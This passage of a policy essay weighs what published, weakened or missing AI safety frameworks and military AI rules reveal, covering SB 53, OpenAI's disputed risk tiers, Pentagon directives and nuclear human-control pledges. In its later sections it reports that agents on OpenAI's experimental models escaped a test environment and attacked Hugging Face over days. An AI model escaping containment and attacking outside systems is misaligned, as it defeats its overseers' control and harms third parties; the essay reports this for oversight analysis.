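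Nine companies are far too few for a reliable estimate, and moving one company from one group to the other would change the result considerably. Scores on current harms are also a poor substitute for measures of the risks that frameworks cover. Meta lost marks over children's safety and xAI over sexualised images made with its Grok model, but neither failure shows whether the company tests for help with biological weapons. On risk assessment, which is closer to what frameworks cover, all five companies that publish one did better than all four that do not. A missing framework may therefore be a reasonable sign that a company hasn't shown anyone its tests for severe risks, but it is a poor measure of how safely the company's products behave.

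### Weaker pledges to pause

Developers can also weaken a framework after publishing it. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's earlier policy had committed it to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Version 3.0, which METR dates to February 2026, committed it only to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors were doing. OpenAI's framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if rivals behaved differently, and Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

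The companies defend such conditions by arguing that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. The reviewers answered that if every developer waits for the others, none will stop. One of them thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Stelling and colleagues had already found weakened commitments in 2025, and complained that without a record of what changed and why, outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

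Outsiders could detect these retreats only because the companies had published the earlier versions. A company that never published a pledge can weaken it unnoticed, so a list of broken or weakened promises will include only companies that published something.

Two of these companies slowed down later in the year despite having weakened their pledges. By late November, 刘 reports, OpenAI had paused some training of its internal models to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic had postponed training its next generation of models from November to January to allow more time for safeguards. An observer judging the two companies only by their revised pledges would have expected less restraint.

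## How promises and legal duties change what silence means

A company can do less than it promises, or more, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they slowed some of their training in 2026. A public promise is therefore evidence to an observer only when a careless company would lose more by making it than a careful one would.

### When a signal is informative

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how employers can use education to judge job applicants. Employers can't see which applicants are able, but able people find it easier to complete a degree. If the degree is hard enough, only they will think it worth the effort. Employers can then treat the degree as a sign of ability, even if the students learned nothing useful.

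Outside audits could work the same way for AI developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors pay 10 more for a developer they believe is careful. A yearly audit costs a careful developer 4, because it already keeps the records, and a careless one 12, because it would first have to build a safety practice. The careful developer would gain 6 from the audit and the careless one would lose 2. Only careful developers would then choose to be audited, so a missing audit would show that a developer is careless.

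If an audit cost 1 for careful and careless developers alike, both would get one, and investors would learn nothing from seeing it. If it cost careful developers 11 and careless ones 20, neither would get one, and investors would learn nothing from its absence. The audit helps investors tell the two apart only if it costs careful developers less than the reward and careless developers more than the reward.

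A page of safety principles takes almost no effort to write. Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that statements of commitment signal ethical intent only if the companies that make them reliably behave better. Rosenstock suggests asking how hard a signal is to fake, but warns that signals requiring large sacrifices may be incompatible with staying competitive.

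### Four kinds of cost

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this reasoning to AI in *Decoding Intentions*. It sorts costly signals by when and how the sender pays:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that will be expensive to break. A developer does this when it publicly promises to test its models before release, because customers and regulators can then punish it for releasing one untested.
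- Sunk costs come at the start, and the sender cannot get them back. Building a large testing facility is an example.
- Installment costs fall due later and keep recurring. A developer that agrees to continuing checks on its systems, or to tools that account for the use of chips in its data centres, has to go on cooperating year after year.
- Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can offset them over time. Research that makes models easier to interpret is expensive at first, but a developer that uses it may save money later by finding faults sooner.

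A published safety policy mostly works by tying the company's hands, because it is a public commitment that the company would suffer for breaking. A company without one may still have spent heavily on the other three kinds of signal, for example by building a testing facility it never advertises. A missing policy is therefore evidence about only one kind of signal.

Patell and Guest, writing about promises between states, point out that a promise reassures others only if breaking it would hurt even a badly intentioned state more than it would help. They add that intentions can change, because new people take charge or the same people come to want something else. Both problems apply to AI developers. A company has the most to gain from breaking a safety promise when it has a powerful model ready to sell, and by then the managers who wrote the promise may have left.

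### What a company risks by publishing voluntarily

A developer that broke a voluntary policy risked little more than bad publicity. It could also rewrite the policy first, as several developers did with their pledges to pause. A vague policy carried even less risk, since nobody could show that the company had broken it. Careless developers could therefore publish voluntary policies almost as easily as careful ones, so a published policy was weak evidence of care.

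A company that declined to publish a safety policy could have done so with little effort. It may have had no safety practice to describe, but it is equally possible that its lawyers saw no reason to give critics a text to quote. Alibaba, for example, had safety teams but no framework. In cases like this, the missing document is better evidence that the company didn't want to be held to a written policy than that nobody there was working on safety.

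### What California requires

California's SB 53 raised the price of both silence and false promises. It took effect at the start of 2026. Under the text enacted in September 2025, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces, a company has to pass two tests before it must publish a framework:

1. It has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. This makes it a "frontier developer".
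2. It and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This makes it a "large frontier developer".

A large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it prominently on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. After any material change, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

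When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under the framework, with their results. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but does not have to publish a framework or a risk assessment.

"Catastrophic" here covers only the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack committed without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the control of the developer or user, so a company can comply fully without publishing anything about bias or children's safety.

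Developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must normally describe what they removed and why, and must keep the full text for five years. Readers can therefore usually tell when a passage has been lawfully redacted. Redaction can explain why parts of a published framework are missing, but not why a developer has published no framework.

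*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, penalizes a large developer that publishes no framework, breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident or makes a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. False statements are exempt if they were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. Only the state's Attorney General can sue.

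California's government can also learn things the public can't. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law. Staff who work on these risks can take suspected violations to the Attorney General, and their employer may not retaliate. The first anonymised summaries of incidents and staff reports are due from January 2027, so until then outsiders can infer almost nothing from not having heard of any.

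### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern as California's SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring the other two. The three states also define a catastrophe similarly, so a company that writes a framework for California has already done much of the work of writing one for New York or Illinois.

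New York's RAISE Act is stricter in some respects. Under the terms Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed it in December 2025, developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act is due to take effect in January 2027.

Federal policy could still change what silence means in these states. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In October, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework laid out by President Trump. A voluntary framework would not by itself remove a company's duties under state law.

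### What silence means once publication is compulsory

If observers can't find a large frontier developer's public framework, either they have missed it or the developer is breaking California law. Before 2026, they could not draw so firm a conclusion from silence, but the conclusion is about legal compliance, not safety practice.

The effect on beliefs about safety practice is less obvious, because the law makes careless developers publish too. The table compares the open commercial developer from earlier, which had a 20% chance of having no safety practice, with the same developer under a legal duty. The figures for the developer under a legal duty are also invented.

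| | Voluntary policy | Required by law |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a policy if the practice is present | 84% | 96% |
| Chance of finding a policy if the practice is absent | 30% | 90% |
| Bayes factor from silence | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Belief that the practice is absent, after silence | 52% | 39% |
| Belief that the practice is absent, after finding a policy | 8% | 19% |

A published policy is much less reassuring once the law requires it. Finding a voluntary policy cut the observer's suspicion from 20% to 8%, but finding a compulsory one barely changes it, because nearly every company has one. The observer has to look instead at what the policy contains and whether the company follows it.

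The figure for silence is less certain because it depends on how willing careless developers are to break the law, which nobody can yet estimate from one year of experience. If 20% of them ignored the law instead of 10%, the Bayes factor would rise to 5.1 and the observer's suspicion to 56%.

Observers also need to know whether the law covers the company. Alibaba easily exceeds the revenue threshold, but to tell whether it is covered, an outsider would also have to know how much computing power went into its models. Safe Superintelligence sells nothing, so it is almost certainly below the revenue threshold and does not have to publish a framework, however advanced its research is.

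Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that the law covers a company, and expects to find no framework for 5% of covered companies and 70% of uncovered ones. If the observer finds nothing, the chance that the company is covered falls to about 3%, so the silence mostly suggests that the company is below a threshold. California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the definitions by January 2027, and it must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can check who is covered.

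### The framework that only regulators see

Under European rules, a developer can have a complete framework that the public never reads. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries this risk if more than 10^25 operations were used in training, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can voluntarily sign the code of practice to show that they meet those duties.

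A company that follows the code sends its full safety framework to the European Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each model. It has to publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove material that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The maximum fine for breaking the underlying duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, so a large company risks a far larger fine in Europe than under California's cap.

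OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the company's framework under SB 53 and, for Europe, the public summary of a longer Safety and Security Framework. A reader who finds something missing from the summary can't tell whether the longer document also lacks it.

Mistral, which signed the European code in 2025, may have filed a framework that outsiders have never seen. An observer could ask the company whether it has. Saying yes would not disclose what its safeguards are, and a false answer would be risky because the regulator knows whether the company filed one.

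Reports on models may also be out of date for lawful reasons. OpenAI decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update, and it considers one unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed or a stronger model is due within a month.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

On 14 September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. The accusation concerned the framework OpenAI had published in May. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had promised to assess each new model and assign it a tier from one to three for each of four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

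OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards mentioned the tiers or had sections matching the four categories. Instead, the cards described tests under OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, under which the company had rated Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks. The Midas Project objected that this framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

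OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

The May framework is less definite than the accusation suggests. In it, OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, its approach to which it calls exploratory. The loss-of-control tiers are also exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself. OpenAI promises to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports, but does not expressly promise to publish each model's tier.

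The missing tier labels are therefore weak grounds for claiming a violation. OpenAI could reasonably argue that Astra's "Critical" rating gave readers more information about cyber risk than a tier number would have.

The complaint about loss of control is stronger. OpenAI says in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it made such an estimate for Astra under the framework, SB 53 required it to publish a summary and the result. If it didn't, its statement in the framework looks inaccurate. OpenAI's best defence would be to show that it published the substance under another heading or in another document.

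### What has happened since

California has also investigated OpenAI over a separate incident in July, when agents running on the company's experimental models got out of a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The state opened a formal investigation in September, according to Duball. The California Attorney General's Office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The office was also monitoring whether AI companies in general were complying with state law.

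According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the attack. Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. Deception by a model can count without any injury, but only if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the law's failure to cover the attack a mistake.

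Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen the law. The request is a weak signal of good practice, since asking for a stricter law puts little burden on a company until legislators pass one.

Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The front page of the Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Unfair competition claims in California can rest on violations of other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part later in the case.

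The complaint alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. No court has yet tested these allegations. They concern how OpenAI ran its experiments and what it told people about them, so even a ruling against the company on these points would not settle whether the system cards broke SB 53.

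The lawsuit shows that a voluntary assurance can carry more legal risk than it appears to. California is using laws that apply to any business to hold OpenAI to its public statements, and the state would have had less evidence to cite against a company that had made no such statements.

### Why a broken promise is stronger evidence than a missing policy

A company that hasn't published a safety policy can offer many innocent explanations. It may have thought publication too risky, or its audiences may have wanted different things. But a company that has promised to publish a particular result has already decided that it can do so safely, and has told observers what to look for. If it then doesn't publish the result, most of those explanations no longer apply.

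As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer clearly promises a loss-of-control rating in every system card, and an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that it skipped the assessment for its latest model. If the developer did the assessment, it would publish the rating 95% of the time. If it didn't, it would invent a rating only 20% of the time, because a false one could bring a penalty. The observer would find any published rating 98% of the time. Failing to find one is therefore about 11.7 times as likely if the developer skipped the assessment than if it did it, which should raise the observer's suspicion from 20% to 74%. This Bayes factor of 11.7 is well above the 4.3 for the open developer's missing policy.

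The result depends heavily on how clear the promise was. If the promise was worded so loosely that a developer that did the assessment would publish a rating only half the time, the factor falls to 1.6 and the suspicion rises only to 28%. OpenAI's wording on tiers is closer to this loose promise, while its statement that it currently estimates loss-of-control risk is closer to a clear one.

The three releases shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence. If OpenAI's lawyers decided in May that the tiers were for internal use, that one decision would explain all three system cards.

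Even a clear breach of a promise is evidence only about what was promised. OpenAI's May framework describes running models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections by default. The July attack shows that the company's isolation failed at least once, but not that it had no isolation in place.

### How enforcement could make developers promise less

The Midas Project had accused OpenAI once before, in February 2026, over GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was about whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that such a model needed them only when the capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, which the company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

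Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the apparent violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He told Fortune that a company can adopt whatever safety plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't break the plan or lie about it.

Three months later, OpenAI published its separate framework for legal compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework would still cover internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI was reacting to the February dispute. Anthropic also keeps its compliance framework apart from its main safety policy. A company could have good reasons to separate the two documents, such as the different definitions in American and European law, but doing so can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the state can penalise it for violating. The ban on false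 statements still applies to both.

By Spence's reasoning, the penalty for breaking a promise affects which developers make it. Suppose a developer gains 5 in trust by making a precise promise and loses 40 to fines, lawsuits and bad press if it breaks the promise. A careful developer that slips 5% of the time expects to lose 2, so it makes the promise. A careless one that slips half the time expects to lose 20, so it doesn't, and observers can tell the two apart. If the penalty were 200, the careful developer would expect to lose 10 and would stop making the promise too. The heavier penalty would remove a useful signal, because a vague framework would no longer distinguish the careless developer from the careful one.

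California's fines alone are too small to push companies toward vaguer commitments, but a company deciding how to word a framework will also consider the lawsuit over Hugging Face and the publicity that the Midas Project can attract. Its lawyers will prefer "where appropriate and practicable" to "always". The developer that wrote the most precise commitments is the most exposed to an accusation of breaking them, while a company that wrote loosely, or was too small for the law to cover, may escape notice.

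Lawmakers could reduce this effect by specifying more of what a framework must contain. If every covered developer had to publish a result for each catastrophic risk named in the statute, none could avoid reporting on a risk by promising less. AEI defends the lighter approach, arguing that transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California still has to make as it implements the law.

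## What silence means for militaries and public agencies

California can penalise a large AI company for publishing no framework, but not an army. Armed forces rely on written orders and have security reasons for keeping them private, so a missing document may mean only that outsiders aren't allowed to read it. Civilian agencies have less need for secrecy, but their staff may use an AI tool for years without recording it anywhere public. In the formula used earlier, the low term for militaries is d, the chance that they publish what they have written, while for civilian agencies it is more often w, the chance that anyone writes it down.

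### The Pentagon's public rule

The best-known public rules on military AI are in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, and the department last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The updated version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

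The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further human input. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve some weapons before development and again before use.

Even a public rule can leave its meaning and scope unclear. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that "appropriate levels," a phrase in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, has never had a clear definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still apply the directive to drones and munitions and overlook the software that chooses their targets. An observer can therefore read the whole directive without learning whether the Pentagon applies it to that software.

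Publishing the directive lets readers check what officials claim about it. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a statement that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's definition covers weapons that need no operator once activated, so the assurance goes further than the text.

That same month, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline fell in early September. If an observer finds only the 2023 text after that date, the update may be late, or the Pentagon may have issued it without publishing it.

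### A silence that suggests reviews are happening

The Pentagon says much less about how it applies the directive. In March 2019 a spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed the senior review. When DefenseScoop asked again for its article *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), officials repeatedly declined to answer and gave no reason.

The Pentagon's earlier answer makes its later silence more informative. To use invented numbers, suppose an observer in 2023 thought there was a 50% chance that some weapon had entered senior review. If none had, the Pentagon might have declined to comment 40% of the time and otherwise repeated its old answer. If one had, it might have declined 95% of the time. Silence would then be about 2.4 times as likely if a review had begun, so the observer's estimate should rise to about 70%. In August 2023, a defence official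 also told DefenseScoop that the process had started but the details were classified.

In this case silence is evidence that a safety practice exists, because the review is the practice, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers were strict. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* says the public lacks even basic information about what types of systems the Pentagon is adopting and how safe they are.

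Congress is trying to learn more. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, listed in AGORA, concerns notification when the Pentagon waives the directive. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft that would write the review process into law and create a central record of failures and near misses. Liang reports that the House version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion and that the Senate's text may not make it into the final bill.

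### Rules that surfaced later

Britain's main rules on military AI were in force before outsiders could read them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024) record that in May 2024 officials told the ministry's ethics advisers they had "recently internally published" a set of directives called JSP 936, and intended to put its first part online "when appropriate". The public version, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is dated November. An outsider who looked for the rules that summer and found nothing would have been wrong to conclude that the ministry had none.

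The second part of the UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 is a toolkit for assessing a project's ethical risks. The public cannot read it, although *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a training tool made with the ministry's research laboratory, acknowledges that it exists. The ministry's *Joint Service Publication (JSP)* page states that its list of JSPs is incomplete. The ministry has released extracts from some JSPs only after information requests.

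American targeting rules have become public in similar ways. The Joint Staff released its targeting manual in 2013 after Micah Zenko, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, filed an information request, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version but did not publish it. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report, based on internal documents, that a person starts each action under the existing rules, while the new doctrine would have AI start some steps under a person's supervision. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not choose and strike targets on their own.

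These cases show that an armed force can have detailed rules while appearing to have none. They can't show how often this happens, because leaks reveal only rules that exist. Armies sometimes have no such rules. A writer on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compared what allied forces had published on AI targeting, then offered five draft procedures for units because formal Australian doctrine had yet to appear.

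### Forces with fewer public rules

China has published position papers on military AI for diplomatic audiences, including one on regulation in 2021 and one on ethics in 2022. Neither is an order to its own forces comparable to Directive 3000.09. Israel has used AI extensively to help find targets and has described its procedures in general terms, but it hasn't published the governing orders. India's armed forces announced a framework for evaluating AI in 2024. Russia has no comparable public directive on who must approve an autonomous weapon.

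A secretive military would publish no AI safety policy whether its private rules were strict, lax or nonexistent, so its silence doesn't show that it is unrestrained. CSIS describes Russia as developing its V2U drone "unburdened by the ethical or regulatory limits the West has". The drone is direct evidence of what Russia is building, and an observer can learn more from it than from any missing document. But it doesn't reveal whether Russian officers have private rules about where and when to use it.

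### Reviews that almost nobody publishes

International law requires most states to review new weapons before using them. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers of an autonomous weapon would ask, for example, whether it can tell soldiers from civilians where the army plans to use it.

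The protocol has more than 170 parties but does not require them to publish their reviews. Researchers have identified only about twenty states with a formal review procedure, and fewer describe theirs in any detail. Britain published an account of its procedure in 2016, but not its reviews of particular weapons. The United States never joined the protocol but has required legal reviews under its own policy since 1974.

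Some American legal reviews of weapons are public. An Army law journal, for example, published opinions in which lawyers explained why they thought sniper ammunition and combat shotguns were lawful. Outsiders could not have found such opinions for most other weapons, although Pentagon policy required reviews of those too.

States that review their weapons seldom publish the reviews, so the lack of a published review for a particular weapon is almost no evidence that none took place. The lack of a published review procedure is a little more informative, because a government can explain which office conducts reviews and what questions it asks without revealing anything about a weapon. But a small army that buys its equipment abroad may rely on the seller's review, or its lawyers may review weapons without a formal procedure.

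### Human control of nuclear weapons

Several nuclear-armed states have made public promises about AI since 2022, so observers can now ask what their earlier silence meant. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. It also made a similar commitment with Britain and France in a paper for a treaty conference.

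The British and French governments described human control as their long-standing policy. If that is true, they had the policy for years before announcing it, so their earlier silence did not mean they lacked one. But outsiders have only the governments' word for this, and a government that had just adopted the policy would also want to call it long-standing.

China had made no such promise by May 2024, when an American arms-control official said that the United States would welcome statements from China and Russia. Western analysts disagreed about the silence. Some worried that China would automate parts of its nuclear forces to respond faster to an attack. Others thought that the Communist Party's leaders, who keep tight control of the country's warheads, would never let a machine make the decision.

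On 16 November 2024, China and the United States jointly affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This supports the second group of analysts only slightly, because either country could make the statement without acting on it, and no inspector can check either country's command system.

The Chinese and American wording also covers less than the British and French promise, which extends to all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). If a computer wrongly reported an incoming attack and a human leader decided whether to respond, that might satisfy the Chinese and American wording, but the British and French wording would require human involvement in the warning as well.

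Russia has not joined these statements, and the resolution names affirmations only by the other four governments. Russia's published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president but doesn't mention AI. Many observers are uneasy because the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to allow retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Accounts usually describe a human crew making the final launch, but outsiders can't verify how the system works now.

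Russia's silence adds little to that concern. Suppose Russia would stay silent 60% of the time if it kept humans in control, because it was saving the promise to bargain with, and only 70% of the time if it did not, because it could easily make a false promise instead. With these invented numbers, a 10% suspicion that Russia does not keep humans in control should rise only to about 11.5%. Information about how Perimeter works today would be far better evidence.

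### Refusing to sign

The same resolution urged nuclear-armed states to adopt and publish policies keeping humans in control, if they had not yet done so. The General Assembly approved it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that all nine nuclear-armed states voted against it or abstained.

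These states may still support human control despite refusing to back the resolution. The United States, Britain and France had already promised much of what it asked for, and they objected that it left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command systems. Russia argued that the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan, which abstained, complained that the text didn't account for differences in how nuclear-armed states manage these systems and what they disclose.

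Votes on military AI more broadly are equally hard to interpret. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States supported a general resolution on the subject in 2024 and opposed a similar one in 2025. Directive 3000.09 did not change between the two votes. The American delegation objected that the 2025 resolution could lead to a system of centralised global control over AI. The Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations.

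Support has also fallen for the declarations from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. More than 50 countries endorsed the first, in The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024. RSIS (2026) counted 40 for the third, agreed in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and noted that neither China nor the United States was among them. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsers, including Pakistan and Ukraine but not Russia, India or Israel.

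Some governments at the summit were reluctant to sign the joint declaration for reasons unrelated to their armies' practices. Delegates cited tension between the United States and its European allies, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

| | Public rules on military AI | Public promise on nuclear weapons and AI | Vote on the nuclear resolution | A Coruña declaration |
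|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Against | Not endorsed |
| Britain | JSP 936, first part | Yes | Against | Endorsed |
| France | Published ethics opinion | Yes | Against | Endorsed |
| China | Diplomatic position papers | Yes | Abstained | Not endorsed |
| Russia | No comparable directive | None named in the resolution | Against | Not endorsed |
| Israel | General statements | None; does not confirm having the weapons | Against | Not endorsed |

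The American row shows that a refusal to sign is poor evidence that a policy is missing. The United States has the most detailed public directive on autonomous weapons of the six, yet it voted against the resolution and did not join the declaration. An observer who wants to know whether an army has rules should look for the rules and give little weight to diplomatic votes.

### The Bosnian genocide case

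Judges have also had to decide what to infer when a state keeps military records secret. Bosnia and Herzegovina sued Serbia at the International Court of Justice for genocide during the war of the 1990s. It wanted the minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, which directed the Yugoslav army. Serbia had already given these to the separate war-crimes tribunal in The Hague, but the versions Bosnia could use had passages blacked out.

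Bosnia asked the court to request the full text from Serbia. The court had the power to do this and, if Serbia refused, to take formal note of the refusal. In its judgment of 26 February 2007, the court said it had not requested the text because Bosnia had extensive evidence from other sources, especially the tribunal's own records. It acknowledged Bosnia's suggestion that it might draw its own conclusions from the missing passages, but did not say that it had drawn any.

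The court found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in 1995. It held that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide and to punish those responsible, but not that Serbia had committed it or been complicit in it.

The court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented. He thought it reasonable to expect that the hidden passages would have shed light on the central questions of what Serbia's leaders intended and whether Serbia was legally responsible for the Bosnian Serb forces' acts. In his view, the court should have asked for the documents. If Serbia had refused, the court could have shifted the burden of proof to Serbia or been readier to draw inferences against it.

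The majority had a precedent for caution. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the court declined to infer that the orders contradicted what the ships had actually done. The court also ruled that when one state has exclusive control of the evidence, its opponent may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence.

Al-Khasawneh was right that the court should have asked Serbia for the unredacted documents. Serbia clearly had them, so ignorance could not explain the gaps, and refusing a direct request would have been stronger evidence than the redactions alone. The judges could also have offered to read the redacted passages in private, to test whether secrecy was the real reason for withholding them. Because the judges did not ask, it is unclear how much Serbia's silence meant.

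Even a refusal would not have shown what the passages contained. Judges at the war-crimes tribunal later used council records in the trial of Momčilo Perišić, a former chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff. In their 2011 judgment, they described how Belgrade had paid and supplied the Bosnian Serb army, though an appeal court acquitted him in 2013. Such material was certainly embarrassing to Serbia, but paying and supplying an army doesn't prove the intent to destroy a people that genocide requires.

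### British AI tools without a public record

Outsiders can estimate how often civilian agencies use tools for which they have published no record, because researchers have found many such tools by other means. Since February 2024, British government departments have had to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts with the public directly. Each record explains what the tool does, what data it uses and how people oversee it. Some exemptions apply, including for national security.

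By late November 2024, the Guardian could find official records for only nine tools, none of them used by the Home Office, the welfare system or the police. Yet by early 2023 the Public Law Project, a London legal charity, had used information requests, contracts and other documents to list more than 40 automated government tools. Even if all nine tools were on that list, more than three-quarters of the listed tools would have had no official record.

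In March 2024 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported in a separate survey that 37% of the 87 public bodies that responded, or about 32, had deployed AI. Nine records could have covered at most nine of them, so at least 23 bodies, or 72%, were using AI without having published a record.

These figures are rough. The rule did not cover some of the tools and bodies, and some of the tools may have gone out of use. The Public Law Project was also looking for systems the government had not disclosed, so its list may contain more unrecorded tools than a random sample would. The rate changed once officials came under pressure to publish. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025, more than three times the November figure, but criticised the slow progress.

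The British register was useful for learning about the tools it listed, but a missing entry was very weak evidence that a department did not use a tool. Suppose an observer in late 2024 thought there was a 50% chance that a department used a particular kind of tool. If departments recorded 22% of the tools they used, and never recorded a tool they didn't have, finding no record should have lowered that estimate only to about 44%.

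### American inventories

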